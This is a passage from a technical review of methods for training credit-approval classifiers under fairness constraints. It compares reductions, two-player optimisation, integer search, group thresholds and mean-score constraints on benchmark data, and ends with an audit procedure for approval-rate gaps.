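Agarwal and colleagues prove that the lottery's error exceeds the lowest possible error by at most $2\nu$ plus a sampling error. Each constraint exceeds its tolerance by at most $(1+2\nu)/B$ plus a sampling error that depends on the size of the group. With $\nu = 0.01$, the bank needs $B = 100$ to keep $(1+2\nu)/B$ to about one percentage point. With two groups, the method may then take up to $16B^2\ln 5/\nu^2$ rounds, or about 2.6 billion. This is a worst case, and the method is usable in practice, but a bank that stops early has no useful bound until it counts approvals.

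The theorem, like the one in *Fair Regression*, assumes that the learner finds the best model in every round, so it does not contradict Woodworth and colleagues' hardness result. In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues used ordinary logistic regression and boosted decision trees with weights.

They tested the method on income, reoffending, bar-exam and Dutch census data, with tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1. On held-out data it matched or beat three older methods, within statistical uncertainty. Most of the methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch data, where the error rose most.

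A bank that wants a single classifier can train one for each value of $\delta$ in a grid and choose among them. On test data, the results were very close to the lottery's. But with four groups the grid has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalised odds, so 20 values per dimension would mean training 8,000 or 64 million classifiers respectively.

The method cannot impose predictive parity, the requirement that approved applicants repay equally often in every group. The classifier determines whose repayments are counted, so the repayment rate is a ratio, not an average over a fixed set of people. In *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018) handle such ratios by requiring every group's rate to lie between two limits and solving the problem for different pairs of limits. If all groups' rates lie between 0.72 and 0.9, for example, the lowest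 is at least 0.8 times the highest.

### A surrogate for the slope and a count for the price

Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, start from the observation that only one of the game's two updates needs a surrogate for the constraint. Gradient descent needs one because it has to know how the constraint changes with the model's weights. Updating the Lagrange multiplier requires only the constraint's current value, which the bank can get by counting.

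For a tolerance $\tau$ on the decision gap, let $g_1 = \widehat{\mathrm{DDP}} - \tau$ and $g_2 = -\widehat{\mathrm{DDP}} - \tau$. Both must be at most 0. Let $\tilde g_1$ and $\tilde g_2$ be smoother functions that are never smaller than these, such as hinge bounds, and let $\hat L$ be the average loss. The method uses two objectives:

$$\text{model: minimise } \lambda_0 \hat L + \lambda_1\tilde g_1 + \lambda_2\tilde g_2 \qquad\qquad \text{prices: maximise } \lambda_1 g_1 + \lambda_2 g_2$$

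The three $\lambda$s are non-negative and add up to 1. Weight moves from the loss to a constraint's surrogate when the decisions violate that constraint, and back to the loss when they satisfy both constraints.

For the ten applicants used earlier, the decision gap is 0.2 and the hinge upper bound on it is 1.80. If the bank adds 1.0 to every score, it approves four people in each group and the gap falls to 0, but the hinge bound rises to 2.00. A penalty weight based on the hinge bound would keep rising even though the approval rates were already equal, while one based on the count would start to fall.

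The method saves the model at regular intervals during training. A linear program then assigns probabilities to the saved models to minimise the average loss while keeping the average constraint values within a small tolerance. An optimal solution needs at most one more model than there are constraints, which makes the lottery practical, since few organisations would want to run many neural networks.

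Cotter and colleagues tested the method on census income data with a linear model. They required the model to recognise high earners in each of four groups (women, men, Black people and white people) at no less than 95% of the rate for high earners overall. The last two columns show the ratio for the two groups that fell short without a constraint:

| Training method | Models in the lottery | Test error | Women | Black people |
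|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1 | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Hinge bound for model and prices | 3 | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Hinge bound for model, count for prices | 3 | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

Using the hinge bound in both roles overcorrected and raised the error. Counting decisions to set the penalty weights nearly achieved the required ratios, with no measurable increase in error. Both ratios in the last row were 95.0% on the training data, so the small shortfall comes from applying the model to new people.

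The theoretical guarantee is weaker than this result suggests. It says that the lottery nearly meets the real constraints and that its loss is close to that of the best model that meets the surrogate constraints. For demographic parity with hinge bounds, no model meets both surrogate constraints unless the two tolerances add up to at least 2, as the previous section showed. At any tolerance below 1 in each direction, the guarantee on the loss therefore compares the lottery with an empty set of models. The paper's lower limit on $\lambda_0$, which the guarantee on the constraints depends on, also disappears. (Neither consequence is in the paper.)

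In a longer paper, *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) prefer constraints to penalties because a required rate means the same thing however many other requirements there are, whereas the weights of several penalties can interact in unexpected ways. They also offer a version of their method that returns a single model, but it has no guarantee.

### Newer solvers for neural networks

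The two-player method can be applied to neural networks unchanged, but its proof no longer holds. *Cooper* (2025), a PyTorch library, includes it. Other recent solvers are easy to use but often constrain something other than decisions.

*Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) reviews the available algorithms and finds none with a convergence guarantee for this setting, where the loss and the constraints are non-convex, non-smooth and estimated from small random batches. It then compares several algorithms in practice, but limits the difference in average loss between groups rather than the difference in approval rates, because approval rates change in jumps.

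Equalising losses did little to narrow the gap in decisions. On income data for 17,917 people in Oklahoma, one of the two algorithms that the researchers considered the best compromise reduced the decision gap between white and non-white people from 19.6 to 16.6 percentage points on test data. (These figures are twice the paper's index, which is half the gap when there are two groups.) The error rate rose from 20.9% to 22.3%.

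A companion paper, *humancompatible.train* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025), constrains approval rates. The data cover 46,144 people in Virginia, divided into five groups by marital status, and each group's rate may differ from the overall rate by at most 0.05. One of the two solvers uses a switching method, taking a step that reduces the loss if the current batch satisfies the constraint and a step that reduces the violation if it does not. Both solvers kept the constraint values within bounds during one-minute runs on a laptop.

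However, the FAIRRET library computes the constraint values from probability scores. The solvers therefore limited gaps between the groups' mean scores, and the experiment does not show how much the groups' decisions would differ after a threshold is applied. Newer solvers can train a constrained network quickly, but the developer still has to choose what to constrain.

### Exact counts and scores on the threshold

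Olfat and Aswani's attempt to constrain decisions exactly was too slow for all but very small datasets. Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (2024), in *Fair and Accurate Regression*, explain why such formulations are slow and improve them. With one threshold at 0, the usual formulation gives every applicant a variable $z_i$ that is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and links it to the score by

$$-M(1-z_i) \;\le\; f(x_i) \;\le\; M z_i$$

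where $M$ is a large number. The decision gap is then the difference between the groups' averages of $z_i$. A solver first lets every $z_i$ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a lower bound on the objective, and then fixes the variables one after another until it has proved which solution is best.

If $M$ is large enough, the solver can start by setting every $z_i$ to ½, whatever the scores are. Every applicant then counts as half approved, so the gap is zero and the first bound is the loss of a model with no fairness constraint. The solver has to fix a great many variables before the fairness constraint affects the bound.

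Deza and colleagues make fractional values costly by linking them to the loss. An applicant with score $v$ and a fractional $z$ counts as a mixture of an approved applicant with score $v_1 \ge 0$ and a refused one with score $v_0 \le 0$. The loss becomes

$$\min_{v_0 \le 0 \le v_1}\;(1-z)\,\ell(v_0) + z\,\ell(v_1) \quad\text{subject to}\quad (1-z)v_0 + z v_1 = v$$

For a repayer with a margin score of 2, the logistic loss is 0.13. If $z = ½$, the lowest-loss mixture has scores of 0 and 4, and the loss is 0.36. Treating a clearly approved applicant as half refused therefore now increases the loss. The problem stays convex, and Deza and colleagues prove that no convex relaxation can be tighter when there is only one applicant or one feature.

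The bank can use this in three ways. It can solve the convex relaxation and use its weights directly, improve those weights one at a time while counting decisions exactly, or run the full integer search. The full search is still limited. In tests with up to 100 people and 41 thresholds, the gap between its best solution and the proven bound averaged 4.9% after at most an hour, compared with 36.6% for the usual formulation. With a single threshold, it solved a problem based on 1,000 celebrity photographs, half of them used for training, within minutes.

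The relaxation alone is much faster than the reductions method. For linear regression with a limit on the gap at every threshold, it took an average of 56 seconds on 20,649 law students, compared with 1,417 seconds for reductions. With strict tolerances, however, the relaxation underestimates the gap and eventually stops making the model any fairer. It also returns a single model, whereas the reductions method returns a lottery over several. When Deza and colleagues examined one such lottery, they found that fair but inaccurate models had low probabilities and accurate but less fair ones had high probabilities, so it matters a good deal which model an applicant draws.

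Their most important finding for the choice of surrogate is that models fitted to the exact count at one threshold, or to a close approximation of it, often achieved parity on the training data but not on new data. These models gave many people scores near 0, so small changes in the features changed the decisions.

This may be because, if all other weights stay fixed, the best value for a weight is either the one that ignores fairness or one that puts somebody's score exactly on a threshold. The count can improve when an applicant's score crosses the threshold, but not when the score moves any further.

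Suppose the bank approves 40 of 100 applicants in each group. Everyone it approves in group A scores well above 0, but ten of the 40 in group B score 0.01. If half of the corresponding people in a new sample fall just below 0, group B's approval rate drops to 35% and the gap is 5 percentage points.

Deza and colleagues note that the covariance constraint and hinge bounds partly avoid this, because both keep changing as scores move away from 0. This supports using smoother proxies, but not averaging raw scores in particular. They propose constraining the gap at several evenly spaced thresholds around 0, even if the bank will only use one, so that a model gains little by placing applicants just beyond the threshold. On the photograph data, the relaxation with 15 thresholds did about as well on new data as the exact method with one, and reached lower decision gaps than the covariance constraint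 or the hinge bounds could. This result comes from a single small dataset, but the remedy also addresses the cause of the problem directly.

### A threshold for each group

The simplest way to equalise decisions is for the bank to train the most accurate model it can and then set a separate threshold for each group. For demographic parity, it can equalise approval rates using only the scores and the groups. To choose the most accurate pair of thresholds that achieves parity, it also needs labels or reliable probabilities.

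Take the ten applicants again and suppose their margin scores are correct log-odds of repayment. With a threshold of 0 for everyone, the bank approves three people in A and two in B, and its expected accuracy is 69.6%. It can achieve parity in several ways:

| Approved in each group | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 60.8% |
| 2 of 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 67.2% |
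| 3 of 5 | 0 | −0.5 | 67.7% |
| 4 of 5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 62.4% |

The best choice is to approve three in each group, which lowers accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. This changes only the decision about the third applicant in B, who has a 40% chance of repaying. With $\lambda = 0.22$, the rule for the most accurate classifier that uses group membership sets the thresholds at probabilities of 0.61 for A and 0.39 for B, which leads to the same six approvals.

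Equalised odds is harder because one threshold per group has to equalise two rates. Suppose a bank willing to approve 20% of defaulters can approve 90% of repayers in A but only 80% in B. To match B exactly, it has to make some decisions in A at random, which makes them less accurate. Allowing a small gap between the groups' rates often makes this unnecessary. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, show that the best thresholds for any allowed gap can be found by solving a linear program.

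### Cruz and Hardt's comparison

Many papers report training methods that beat group thresholds. Cruz and Hardt argue that such comparisons are often unfair, because the thresholds must meet exact equality but the new method need not, or because the two start from models of different quality.

They tested 20 methods. Four were standard models without a fairness constraint: boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The other 16 each combined such a model with one of five fairness methods, including both versions of the reductions approach. In each of 11 experiments on six tabular datasets, they trained 50 models per method with randomly chosen settings, for 11,000 models in all. The main experiments used US census surveys of 0.6 to 2.3 million people, with four racial groups and equalised odds as the fairness rule.

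To make the models comparable, Cruz and Hardt "unprocessed" each one by choosing group thresholds for accuracy alone. They then took the most accurate unprocessed model and reset its thresholds for every level of unfairness, in steps of 0.01. On every dataset, this model matched or beat all 1,000 others at every level, within 95% confidence intervals.

On three of the five main datasets, the most accurate model came from a fairness method, so such methods can improve the scores themselves. Some also use far more computing time. The reductions lottery, for example, took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees.

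The result has a theoretical basis, since group thresholds are close to the best possible method for equalised odds when a model's scores are close to the true probabilities. Boosted trees probably produce such scores on large tables of census data. Cruz and Hardt did not test on images or text, and they did not test demographic parity, SearchFair, the two-player method or an explicit mean-score constraint.

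However, one of the fairness methods, the correlation remover, is closely related to that constraint. It transforms the features so that they no longer correlate with group membership. At full strength, it gives every linear model trained on the transformed features equal mean scores across groups. With boosted trees it produced poor trade-offs, and no model based on logistic regression came near the best trade-offs. The second result may be due more to logistic regression than to equal means.

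### The use of group membership

In Cruz and Hardt's comparison, the bank can use an applicant's group when it decides, which it must do to apply separate thresholds. Celis and colleagues note that this can result in disparate treatment. Deza and colleagues write that in sensitive settings the law often requires decisions that do not use group membership.

Both papers are by computer scientists, and neither settles the law for a particular lender. The law is more explicit for American employers. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids them to use different cutoff scores on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, so they cannot simply adopt the method that did best in Cruz and Hardt's study.

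The other three routes need group membership only in training. They have to rely on features that predict membership, which usually reduces accuracy more than separate thresholds do.

| Route | What the theory guarantees | Practical scale | Random decisions | Group needed when deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reductions | Small gap and near-lowest error, if the learner solves every weighted problem | Millions of people, at about ten times the training time | Yes, except with a grid search | No |
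| Two-player method | Small gap on the training data, if some model meets the surrogate constraints and those and the loss are convex | Any model trained by gradient descent | Yes, among a few models | No |
| Exact integer search | Best solution on the training data, if the search finishes | Hundreds of people with one threshold | No | No |
| Strong convex relaxation | None for the decision gap | Tens of thousands of people in about a minute | No | No |
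| Group thresholds | Equal rates on the data used to set them | Millions of people, at little cost beyond training | Sometimes, for equalised odds | Yes |

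## How much the choice matters on real data

The covariance constraint became popular partly because it worked when its inventors, Zafar, Valera and colleagues, tested it with linear models on two datasets. The Adult dataset describes 45,222 people from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict who earns more than \$50,000, and the groups are women and men. The other dataset covers 41,188 clients in a bank's marketing campaign. The task is to predict who will take out a term deposit, and the groups are clients aged 25 to 60 and everyone else. All results are averages over five random splits, with 70% of the people used for training and 30% for testing.

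Without a constraint, logistic regression was 84.6% accurate on the Adult data and gave positive decisions to 8% of women and 26% of men, a ratio of 0.31. On the marketing data it was 91.1% accurate and gave positive decisions to 6% of clients aged 25 to 60 and 25% of the others, a ratio of 0.24. Both ratios are far below four-fifths.

As Zafar and colleagues tightened the limit on the covariance, the decision gap also shrank, and both approached zero at roughly the same point. On the Adult data, the curves for training and test data were almost indistinguishable. Accuracy in their plots ranges from about 79% to 85% on the Adult data and from 90% to 91% on the marketing data. Two linear inequalities removed nearly all of a gap of 18 or 19 percentage points with a moderate loss of accuracy.

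The constrained models reached parity differently on the two datasets. On the Adult data, they gave positive decisions to more women and fewer men. On the marketing data, they only withdrew positive decisions from the younger and older clients, because that reduced accuracy less. A bank might not want to lose customers this way, so Zafar and colleagues also proposed a method in which the developer sets the largest acceptable training loss and minimises the covariance within that limit. The developer can also add constraints that protect people who already have a positive decision. The problem remains convex, and the method reached a zero gap in training. Models with the extra protection gave more positive decisions in both groups and were less accurate at the same gap.

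The constraint did less well in another of their tests, where the model could also use group membership. On the Adult data it left a gap of 0.09, about half the original one. Separate thresholds for the two groups reduced the gap to 0.01, with an accuracy of 82.8% instead of 83.9%. On the marketing data the constraint left a gap of only 0.01. A likely reason for the Adult result is that a model with access to group membership can equalise the means by shifting all of one group's scores by the same amount, which leaves any difference in spread unchanged. Without that access, the model has to put less weight on the features that differ between the groups, which also tends to make the two distributions more alike in other ways.

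Their artificial data give an idea of how much the constraint can reduce accuracy. Both sets had two features, which were rotated in one group relative to the other. In the harder set, logistic regression gave positive decisions to 21% of one group and 87% of the other. The tighter of two covariance limits brought these rates to 47% and 46%, but accuracy fell from 87% to 60%. Even with a covariance limit of zero, a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which can draw curved boundaries, gave rates of 45% and 37%, with an accuracy of 56%. Half the labels were positive, so random guessing would have been 50% accurate.

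### The 2020 comparison

Lohaus and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets in 2020 and got much worse results for the mean-score constraint. Their models score people by similarity to at most 1,000 training examples, and are linear with a linear kernel and flexible with an RBF kernel. They required exactly equal mean scores in training, repeated each experiment ten times, and chose the other settings by cross-validation for accuracy alone. No model could use group membership in its decisions.

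The table gives the average decision gap for demographic parity on test data, with the error rate in brackets. The last column gives the error rate of a classifier that makes the same decision for everyone and so has no gap.

| Data | Kernel | No constraint | Equal mean scores | SearchFair | Same decision for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | linear | 0.25 (16%) | 0.21 (16%) | 0.02 (19%) | 48% |
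| CelebA | RBF | 0.20 (15%) | 0.17 (15%) | 0.01 (17%) | 48% |
| Adult | linear | 0.25 (19%) | 0.00 (24%) | 0.00 (24%) | 24% |
| Adult | RBF | 0.21 (18%) | 0.20 (18%) | 0.01 (24%) | 24% |
| Dutch census | linear | 0.17 (19%) | 0.03 (23%) | 0.02 (23%) | 48% |
| Dutch census | RBF | 0.16 (19%) | 0.13 (20%) | 0.02 (23%) | 48% |
| COMPAS | linear | 0.20 (34%) | 0.03 (42%) | 0.03 (45%) | 46% |
| COMPAS | RBF | 0.20 (32%) | 0.12 (35%) | 0.07 (40%) | 46% |
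| Communities and Crime | linear | 0.65 (16%) | 0.15 (27%) | 0.01 (33%) | 34% |
| Communities and Crime | RBF | 0.67 (14%) | 0.45 (20%) | 0.02 (32%) | 34% |
| German Credit | linear | 0.05 (25%) | 0.07 (25%) | 0.04 (26%) | 29% |
| German Credit | RBF | 0.05 (25%) | 0.06 (25%) | 0.05 (25%) | 29% |

The figures for equal mean scores come from Zafar and colleagues' version. Donini and colleagues' version differed from it by at most 0.03. The two-player method, which also counts decisions, kept the gap at or below 0.06 throughout.

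Equalising mean scores fails most clearly on CelebA. The task was to use 38 yes-or-no descriptions of a celebrity photograph to predict whether the person is smiling, and the groups were women and men. With the linear kernel, the constraint cut the mean-score gap from 0.51 to 0.02 but the decision gap only from 0.25 to 0.21. SearchFair's models had a mean-score gap of 0.42 and a decision gap of 0.02, and their error was three points higher. Sampling error in the test data cannot explain the difference, because the test set had more than 190,000 photographs.

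On the Dutch data the linear kernel did well, and SearchFair was hardly better. On COMPAS it reached the same gap as SearchFair with three points less error. The zero gap on the Adult data means little, because the model had an error of 24% and predicted a low income for practically everybody, as did every fair method with the linear kernel. Zafar and colleagues' error on the same data never rose that high. Lohaus and colleagues had dropped four features, including capital gains and losses, which may be why fairness increased error so much more in their version.

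With the RBF kernel, the constraint removed little of the gap in decisions on any dataset, and almost none on the Adult data. Part of the reason is that equal mean scores in training did not always carry over to new people. On COMPAS the mean-score gap on test data was 0.24, which Lohaus and colleagues attribute to overfitting. On CelebA and the Adult data it was only 0.02, so the constraint held on new people, but the decisions were still unequal. More training data would therefore help on COMPAS but not on the other two datasets.

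Zafar and colleagues had reported that linear and RBF kernels performed very similarly on the Adult and marketing data. The two papers used different features, training sets and settings, and neither isolates the cause of the disagreement.

The German dataset is too small to distinguish the methods, since it leaves only 300 people for testing. If 100 of them are in one group and 200 in the other, and the model approves 80%, the gap in approval rates has a standard error of about 0.05. Because the table averages absolute gaps, even a model with no true gap would average about 0.04.

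For equal opportunity, the decisions on the Dutch and German data were already nearly equal without a constraint. The results for the other four were:

| Data | Kernel | No constraint | Equal mean scores | SearchFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | linear | 0.26 (16%) | 0.22 (16%) | 0.01 (17%) |
| CelebA | RBF | 0.16 (15%) | 0.16 (15%) | 0.02 (16%) |
| Adult | linear | 0.18 (19%) | 0.09 (20%) | 0.00 (24%) |
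| Adult | RBF | 0.24 (18%) | 0.15 (19%) | 0.05 (20%) |
| COMPAS | linear | 0.24 (34%) | 0.00 (46%) | 0.01 (45%) |
| COMPAS | RBF | 0.23 (33%) | 0.21 (33%) | 0.09 (38%) |
| Communities and Crime | linear | 0.55 (15%) | 0.12 (22%) | 0.14 (22%) |
| Communities and Crime | RBF | 0.65 (14%) | 0.30 (17%) | 0.30 (19%) |

The contrast is again largest on CelebA. SearchFair closed almost the whole gap and raised error by one point, while equalising mean scores left 0.22 of the original 0.26 gap. On COMPAS, the linear models closed the gap by becoming almost constant.

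The last two rows show that SearchFair's near-zero gaps on test data are mostly limited to demographic parity. On the crime data it did no better than equal mean scores, and with the RBF kernel both left a gap of 0.30. SearchFair counts decisions on its training data. Here that data covers 1,500 communities, only about a third of which have a positive label, so the count is a poor guide to decisions on new communities.

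### Choosing settings with fairness in mind

The poor results with the RBF kernel depend on how one chooses the complexity penalty. In the earlier test on the Adult census data, with 1,000 people for training and 1,000 for testing, Lohaus and colleagues found that tightening the fairness tolerance reduced the decision gap only when this penalty was strong. Cross-validation for accuracy tends to favour weaker penalties, and therefore models on which the constraint has no effect.

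A defender of the constraint can reply that the settings could be chosen differently. Donini and colleagues had proposed discarding every setting whose accuracy is below 90% of the best, then taking the fairest of the rest. Lohaus and colleagues tried this in their supplement, along with a rule that takes the most accurate setting with a decision gap below 0.05. With either rule, the models with equal mean scores became as fair as SearchFair's on most datasets. The exceptions, all with the linear kernel, were CelebA for both fairness criteria and Adult for equal opportunity.

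Lohaus and colleagues answer that this confuses settings that control fairness with those that control complexity, so nobody can tell whether the constraint or the selection made the model fair. They prefer a method that finds a fair classifier in any given family of models without elaborate cross-validation.

This seems right as a point about what the constraint itself achieves, but a bank that only wants a fair model may not care. Selecting settings by the decision gap means counting decisions, as SearchFair also does, and it adds almost no computation if the bank is cross-validating anyway. But the bank can only choose among the models it has trained. There were 25 combinations of settings with the RBF kernel and only five with the linear kernel, which may be one reason selection failed with the linear kernel. SearchFair varies the penalty weight directly, so it can search for a fair model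 between two unfair ones.

### Neural networks and newer data

These figures are more than six years old and come from small kernel models, but later tests with linear models broadly agree with them. In Yao and colleagues' 2023 experiments, a penalty on the mean-score gap removed most, but not all, of the decision gap.

Padh and colleagues moved to a neural network with two hidden layers. Their surrogate is $\tanh(3\max(0,f))$, which counts every refused person as exactly 0 and clearly approved people as nearly 1. They trained on 10,000 people from each dataset, except COMPAS, where they used 3,000. They took the results for the older methods from Lohaus and colleagues' paper. For demographic parity:

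| Data | No constraint | Network with tanh surrogate | Equal mean scores, as copied | SearchFair, as copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.19 (17%) | 0.09 (18%) | 0.20 (18%) | 0.00 (24%) |
| COMPAS | 0.20 (32%) | 0.04 (32%) | 0.03 (42%) | 0.03 (45%) |
| Dutch census | 0.16 (18%) | 0.08 (19%) | 0.03 (23%) | 0.02 (23%) |
| CelebA | 0.20 (15%) | 0.06 (16%) | 0.17 (15%) | 0.01 (17%) |

Padh and colleagues conclude that their network loses the least accuracy. The only other fairness method with a lower error in the table is equal mean scores, which did one point better on CelebA but left a much larger gap. The older methods were meant to close the gap completely, whereas the network was chosen from the range of models produced by a training run, using a rule that picked a compromise between accuracy and fairness. On three of the four datasets, the network was more accurate than SearchFair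 but less fair, so the table doesn't show which has the better trade-off there. On COMPAS, the network nearly matched SearchFair's gap with 13 points less error.

The column for equal mean scores also mixes kernels, with the RBF kernel used for Adult and CelebA and the linear kernel for the other two datasets. This difference in model flexibility is the main reason equal means appear to work on COMPAS and fail on the Adult data.

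Buyl and colleagues trained larger networks, with three hidden layers, on four datasets, including ACSIncome, a more recent collection of US census data. They used ten random seeds per setting. Their penalties reduced violations of demographic parity and equal opportunity with little loss of predictive power, measured by how well the model ranks people. But they measured these violations on probability scores, so a bank that approves everyone above 0.5 can't tell from these results how much its decisions would differ between groups.

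Neither study shows how unequal a network's decisions remain once its mean scores are equal. Bendekgey and Sudderth's raw-score penalty failed in a deep network, and the correlation remover gave poor trade-offs with boosted trees in Cruz and Hardt's comparison. Both results are consistent with the 2020 finding that flexible models need a constraint that counts decisions. The sizes of the gaps found in 2020 are specific to those datasets and kernels, and there is no reason to expect the same numbers from a network.

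### When equal means are likely to be enough

Model flexibility is the best single predictor in these results of how far equalising mean scores reduces the demographic parity gap. The German data had almost no gap to remove. On the other five datasets, equalising mean scores removed between 5% and 40% of the gap with the more flexible RBF kernel. With the linear kernel, it removed between 77% and 100% on four datasets, though on Adult only by making the model nearly constant, and 16% on CelebA.

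Using a linear model therefore does not guarantee that equalising mean scores will equalise decisions. This may be because CelebA's features are yes-or-no descriptions, and some, such as baldness, are rare and almost confined to one sex. Suppose 5% of the men in the photographs are bald. Adding 10 to the weight on baldness raises the men's mean score by 0.5, about the gap the constraint had to close, but can change the decisions for only 5% of them. This explanation is a conjecture, because Lohaus and colleagues do not report the weights, and the penalty on large weights and the errors on bald men who are not smiling would both discourage such a large weight. A developer can check for the problem by looking for large weights on rare features.

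The shape of the score distributions determines whether equal mean scores lead to equal approval rates. If the features are normally distributed in both groups with the same covariance matrix, every linear score has the same spread in both groups. Equalising the means then makes the score distributions identical, so the approval rates are equal at every threshold. Real features never meet these conditions exactly, but a developer can compare the standard deviations and histograms of the two groups' scores after training. If they look alike, the approval rates will usually be close too.

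If the spreads differ, the result depends on the threshold. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with mean 0 in both groups, and the standard deviation is 1 in group A and 1.5 in group B:

| Threshold | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap, percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 25.2% | 9.4 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 9.1% | 6.8 | 0.25 |

A bank that tested this model at a threshold of 0 would find nothing wrong. If it later raised the threshold to 1, it would fail a four-fifths test, although the model and its mean scores had not changed. Equal means are most dependable when the bank approves about half its applicants, the distributions are symmetric, and the threshold stays fixed. They are least dependable when few people are selected, as with scholarships or senior jobs, because the outcome then depends on the upper tails of the distributions.

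Equalising mean scores can fail for rare groups even when the model is linear. When Zafar and colleagues constrained five racial categories on the Adult data at once, the rates became nearly equal for every group except "Other". That group makes up 0.8% of the people, or about 250 in each training set, and Zafar and colleagues attribute the failure to a poor estimate of the covariance. Counting decisions instead does not solve this problem, because a count from 250 people is also noisy.

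Whether a linear model is adequate also depends on the tolerance. Where a linear model did well in the 2020 comparison without becoming constant, it left a gap of about 0.03. That is small enough for a bank that accepts a gap of 0.05 and approves half its applicants, but where few people are selected, a gap of 0.03 can fail the four-fifths rule. The 0.03 is also an average over ten runs, so some models had larger gaps. For equal opportunity on the Adult data, the linear models' gap averaged 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.06 between runs.

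The mean-score constraint is therefore reasonable for a linear model with common features, similar spreads, large groups and a fixed threshold, provided that somebody counts the decisions afterwards. With a flexible model, the bank will probably need to count them during training or model selection as well.

### A short audit

The count takes little work, and it is the same whichever method produced the model:

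1. Set aside people who played no part in training or in the choice of settings, penalty weights and thresholds.
2. Apply the threshold that the bank will actually use. Report each group's approval rate, the difference between the rates and their ratio. For equal opportunity, do this among people whose true label is positive.
3. Report the mean-score gap for the same people, and state whether the scores are log-odds or probabilities.
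4. Give both gaps an error bar.
5. Compare the error rate with that of a model that gives everyone the same decision.

The last step would have exposed the zero gaps on the Adult data. It helps to report the gaps in both mean scores and approval rates because they reveal different problems. If the mean scores are equal but the approval rates differ, the constraint has failed at its purpose. When only the approval rates are equal, the current decisions pass, but the groups' approval rates must differ at some other thresholds, so the bank should count approvals again before changing its threshold.

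For approval rates $r_A$ and $r_B$ among $n_A$ and $n_B$ people, the standard error of the decision gap is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{r_A(1-r_A)}{n_A} + \frac{r_B(1-r_B)}{n_B}}$$

For the mean-score gap, replace $r(1-r)$ with the variance of the group's scores. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. With approval rates near 50%, the decision gap has these margins:

| People in A | People in B | Standard error | 95% margin |
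|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.071 | ±0.14 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.052 | ±0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.022 | ±0.04 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.010 | ±0.02 |

Suppose the bank tests 1,000 people in each group and approves 520 in A and 470 in B. The measured gap is 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.006 to 0.094. The bank can be fairly confident that its model gives group A a higher approval rate, but it cannot tell whether the true gap is within a tolerance of 0.05. The intervals are wider for equal opportunity, which compares approval rates only among people who would repay. If half of each group would repay, the standard error rises from 0.022 to 0.032.

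The formula covers only random variation in the test sample. To measure how much the gap depends on the training sample, the bank has to retrain on several random splits, as Lohaus and colleagues did, and report the spread of the signed gaps. Averages of absolute gaps never reach zero, even for a fair method, and they don't show whether the models favour the same group each time.
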